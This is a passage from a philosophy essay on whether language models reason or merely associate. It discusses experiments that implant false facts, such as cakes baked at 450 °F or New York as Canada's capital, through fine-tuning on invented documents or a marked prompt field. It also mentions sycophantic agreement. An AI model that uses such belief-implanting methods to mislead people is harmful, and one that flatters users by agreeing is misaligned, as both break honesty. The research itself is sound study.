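The list also omits editing the weights, which Gottlieb and colleagues set aside for lack of space. Rank-One Model Editing seems more direct than a change of temperature because it targets one fact, but it does not involve showing the model a signal without its outcome or giving it a score. Editing does not give the model a reason, so it is not evidence of inference. It does suggest that there are direct ways to change a model other than extinction and counterconditioning.

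### Is every weight update extinction?

The "sleep furiously" example fits extinction well because the extra text contains one word without the other. But training text can also contain arguments, corrections and evidence. If every change that such text makes to the weights counts as extinction or counterconditioning, then no text could count as giving the model a reason, and the second premise would be true by definition. People's brains also change physically when they learn from an argument, but we do not conclude that the argument worked by extinction.

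One experiment could distinguish association from inference without relying on definitions. Suppose that a model answers "vermilion" to questions about joy after training on the invented passage. Researchers then train one copy on text that mentions joy many times without vermilion, which is ordinary extinction, and another on a note explaining that the passage linking the two words was a hoax. The note puts the words together again, so if training only strengthens links between words that occur together, the second copy should become more likely to answer "vermilion". If it became less likely, even on questions worded quite differently from the note, extinction could not explain the change. The researchers would also need a third copy for comparison, trained on a note of similar length that confirmed the passage.

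Even if all training were conditioning, it could produce something other than associations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a child whose father makes dinner whenever he comes home. From the same pairings, the child may come to think of dinner when the father arrives, or may learn that if he is home, dinner will come soon. Inference can also lead to association, since someone who has often drawn the same conclusion from the same premises may come to move straight from the premises to the conclusion by association.

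Gottlieb and colleagues agree that an associative mechanism does not have to produce associative thought. They point out that their thesis would be trivially true of any neural network if it were not about mental processes. But their case for describing further training as extinction relies largely on how the weights change during that training. To settle what kind of process the training has altered, they would need to show that the meaning of the text has no effect beyond which items occur together.

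### Must a belief be stored in the weights?

The argument about conversation depends on the claim that a model's beliefs are in its weights. This is plausible for lasting beliefs, such as the belief that Paris is in France. But Gottlieb and colleagues also count passing judgements as thoughts, and people can act on those. A man with severe amnesia might hear that a bridge is closed and take another road. By evening he has forgotten about the bridge, but he still had a reason for his detour. A language model's activations also carry information from earlier to later parts of a conversation, so the model's passing judgements, if it makes any, could be located in its activations.

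It would also be inconsistent to say that fixed weights rule out change by reasons but not change by extinction. In small error-correcting networks, a link formed within a prompt faded when the signal kept appearing without the outcome, although the weights stayed the same. If fixed weights mean that a conversation cannot change a transition, then this fading was not extinction either.

An effect of a prompt need not be a change of belief. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) defines a model's beliefs by its stated answers and the actions it chooses, so anything in the prompt that alters them produces a "belief shift". This measure is convenient, but it detects only causal sensitivity, so a model that repeats a user's opinion to be agreeable would count as having changed its beliefs.

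Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to make a prompt work more like stored knowledge. They fine-tuned a model with eight billion weights on documents about many invented facts, and put the relevant fact in a marked field before each document. They then put new false facts in the field, for example that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas. To test whether the model would use the fact, they asked it for help with a travel guide to Canada's capital. They counted an answer only if it used the fact without mentioning the field as its source.

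On simple questions, the original model met this standard 9% of the time. Training on 100 facts raised the figure to 65%, and training on 10,000 raised it to 86%. Training gave the weights a general tendency to treat whatever was in the field as known, without storing the new facts themselves. Sutradhar and Roger also read off which words a layer's activations pointed towards. In the original model, a false fact brought up words such as "false" and "wrong", but in the trained model it did so no more than a true fact did.

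When a user objected, the model gave up the new facts more easily than a model gave up facts it had learned through its own fine-tuning. This may mean that it was only going along with the new facts, as a lawyer accepts a client's innocence for a trial, though people also give up something they have just read more easily than something they have met thousands of times. Sutradhar and Roger say only that the model behaves as if it believed the facts. Their results suggest that the location of a fact is a poor test of belief, since a fact that is only in the prompt can guide a model's answers in much the same way as one in its weights.

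### Facts implanted by training

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied facts in a model's weights. For each of 24 false claims, they fine-tuned a large model on 40,000 invented articles, textbook passages and other documents that treated the claim as true, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. One claim was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450 °F, when the normal temperature is about 350 °F.

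The models applied the claims to tasks that were not directly about them. A model trained on the cake documents might use the higher temperature in code for a smart oven, or take it into account when estimating a bakery's spending on equipment maintenance. A false law of gravity affected one model's estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. A bare link between "cake" and "450" would not lead a model to estimate a higher maintenance budget. To reach that answer, the model has to connect the temperature with wear on the ovens, and wear with cost.

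This is better evidence of inference than a correct answer to a direct question, but it is not decisive. The documents described an imagined world in which the claim was true, including some of the claim's implications, so some of the intermediate steps might have been in the training data. Slocum and colleagues found that varied documents worked much better than paraphrases of one description, but one would expect this whether the models built up a connected picture or formed many separate links.

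The models' beliefs did not always fit together. One model solved physics problems using the false law of gravity, in which the force falls with the cube of distance instead of the square. But when asked to find the errors in a text that stated the law, it correctly identified the law as false. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) also lists damage to a model's abilities and to the coherence of its preferences as side effects of fine-tuning on such documents.

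### Does a good reasoner give way?

Slocum and colleagues also tested how firmly the models held the claims. They told the models that their training had included something false and asked them to reason from first principles. In another test, a second language model pointed out contradictions over four turns. Models trained on the documents mostly kept to the claims, except for some of the most absurd ones. Models given a claim only in a persuasive prompt often abandoned it.

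Slocum and colleagues treat this firmness as a sign of deep belief, but on the test by Mandelbaum and Quilty-Dunn, failing to respond to good arguments is a sign of association. The firmness alone does not establish either conclusion. Someone who has read thousands of independent reports in favour of a claim has good reason to doubt a stranger who denies it. The models also produced counterarguments and cited supporting details, unlike a person who just feels nauseous at the smell of lutefisk. But those details came from the same documents as the claim, so a model could have linked them with it without treating them as evidence for it.

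How a model responds to weak and strong reasons is more informative than whether it gives way to an objection. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) distinguishes replies that merely apply pressure, such as "I don't think that's right, are you sure?", from replies that supply new evidence, such as a relevant reference note. A reasoner should respond mainly to the evidence. As the title indicates, making a model less willing to yield to pressure can also make it worse at revising its answers when it should. The objections Sutradhar and Roger used combined the two, since the user expressed doubt and then claimed to have checked authoritative references. A model that gave way could have been yielding to the pressure or trusting the user's report.

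The amount of earlier evidence should matter as well. Suppose one coin has come up heads in 5 of 10 tosses and another in 50 of 100. The best guess for the next toss of either coin is a 50% chance of heads. Each coin then comes up heads in 12 of 16 new tosses. Counting all the tosses, the proportion of heads rises to 17/26 (about 65%) for the first coin, but only to 62/116 (about 53%) for the second. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) uses a similar test, in which a model reads 8, 16 or 32 new outcomes of a coin and predicts the next one.

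The Rescorla–Wagner rule with a fixed learning rate keeps no count of past trials. If the earlier heads and tails were evenly mixed, the rule would change its prediction by about the same amount for both coins. A model that changed its prediction less for the coin with the longer record would be doing something this rule cannot do. That would not prove it was making inferences, because some associative theories let the learning rate change with experience.

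Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, make the standard analysis harder to apply. If the written steps help to produce the answer, the transition from question to answer is indirect, although each step might still lead to the next by association. Gottlieb and colleagues warn against concluding from a model's abilities that the model itself makes inferences. The human visual system also solves problems that require inference, such as working out how far away something is, without the person inferring anything. The comparison is less convincing for a model that writes down its steps and then uses them, because those steps are part of what the whole model does rather than the hidden work of one component.

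A model's written steps may still not be the source of its answer. Slocum and colleagues let a reasoning model think about implanted claims for longer, up to about 1,200 tokens, and found that this hardly weakened its belief in them. In one case the model noted that the common advice for cakes was 350 °F, but chose 450 °F anyway. Models rarely changed a view they had settled on early in their reasoning. Slocum and colleagues suspect that the usual training gives models little reason to question firmly held beliefs. The models in these experiments are smaller or older than today's best ones, and Sutradhar and Roger expect more capable models to be better at noticing when a supplied fact conflicts with what they know. Researchers could check whether the steps matter by changing one and seeing whether the answer changes as the new step would justify.

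### Buckner on cognition and association

The philosopher Cameron Buckner doubts that there is a sharp line between association and inference. He argued in 2019, as summarised by Gottlieb and colleagues, that inference at its simplest is a refined form of association. Lions do not usually hunt giraffes, but one group has learned that a giraffe stuck in a sandy riverbed cannot kick them. A lioness in this group compares the scene with earlier ones and judges it to be one of the safe ones. She follows no logical rule, but she treats giraffes differently depending on the context. She makes a bad inference if a thin layer of sand misleads her into attacking a giraffe that can still kick.

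If this counts as inference, much of what language models do probably counts too, provided that they represent anything. They are very good at responding to similarities between situations and at treating the same word differently in different contexts. Models could then think only by association and still make inferences.

Buckner (2011), in *Two Approaches to the Distinction between Cognition and ‘Mere Association’*, explains why animal psychologists have struggled with the same distinction. They usually accept that an animal's behaviour involves cognition only after ruling out association. But some combination of associative models can now reproduce almost any behaviour. If every behaviour has an associative explanation, and associative explanations exclude cognitive ones, then cognition seems to explain nothing.

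Buckner replies that this argument uses "associative" in two senses. A scientist's model is associative if it consists of nodes and links, whereas a process in an animal is merely associative if it lacks the flexibility of cognition. A model made of links can describe a cognitive process, just as a black-and-white photograph can show a person in colourful clothes. Programmers have even written the Rescorla–Wagner rule, a standard associative model, as a set of symbolic rules. So the form of a description does not show what kind of process it describes. The same is true of language models, since researchers can describe any ordinary feed-forward layer, even one with random weights, as an associative memory.

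The alternative is to test how flexibly an animal uses what it has learned. In experiments from the 1970s, Emil Menzel's team carried chimpanzees around an enclosure along a winding path while hiding food in 18 places. When the chimpanzees were free to collect the food, they mostly took efficient new routes. A chain of associations from each place to the next would have led them to retrace the path. Slocum's tests of implanted facts are similar because they require a model to use a claim for a purpose that the documents did not have.

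Buckner thinks that such tests are not enough alone either. "Flexible behaviour" is too vague to test until someone turns it into a particular task, and passing one task may reveal little about how a system will do on the next. Researchers have to use models and behavioural tests to correct each other. For language models, this suggests asking how widely a particular transition generalises and what kinds of evidence change it, rather than classifying all of a model's transitions at once.

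None of this can establish that a language model has mental states. Gottlieb and colleagues openly assume that models represent the world and make transitions between mental states, and they argue only about what those transitions would be like if the assumption is true. A model's failure to respond to reasons could not support that assumption. Nobody can argue a paramecium out of jerking backwards at a vibration, or a copper wire out of bending, but this is no evidence that either has an association between two ideas.
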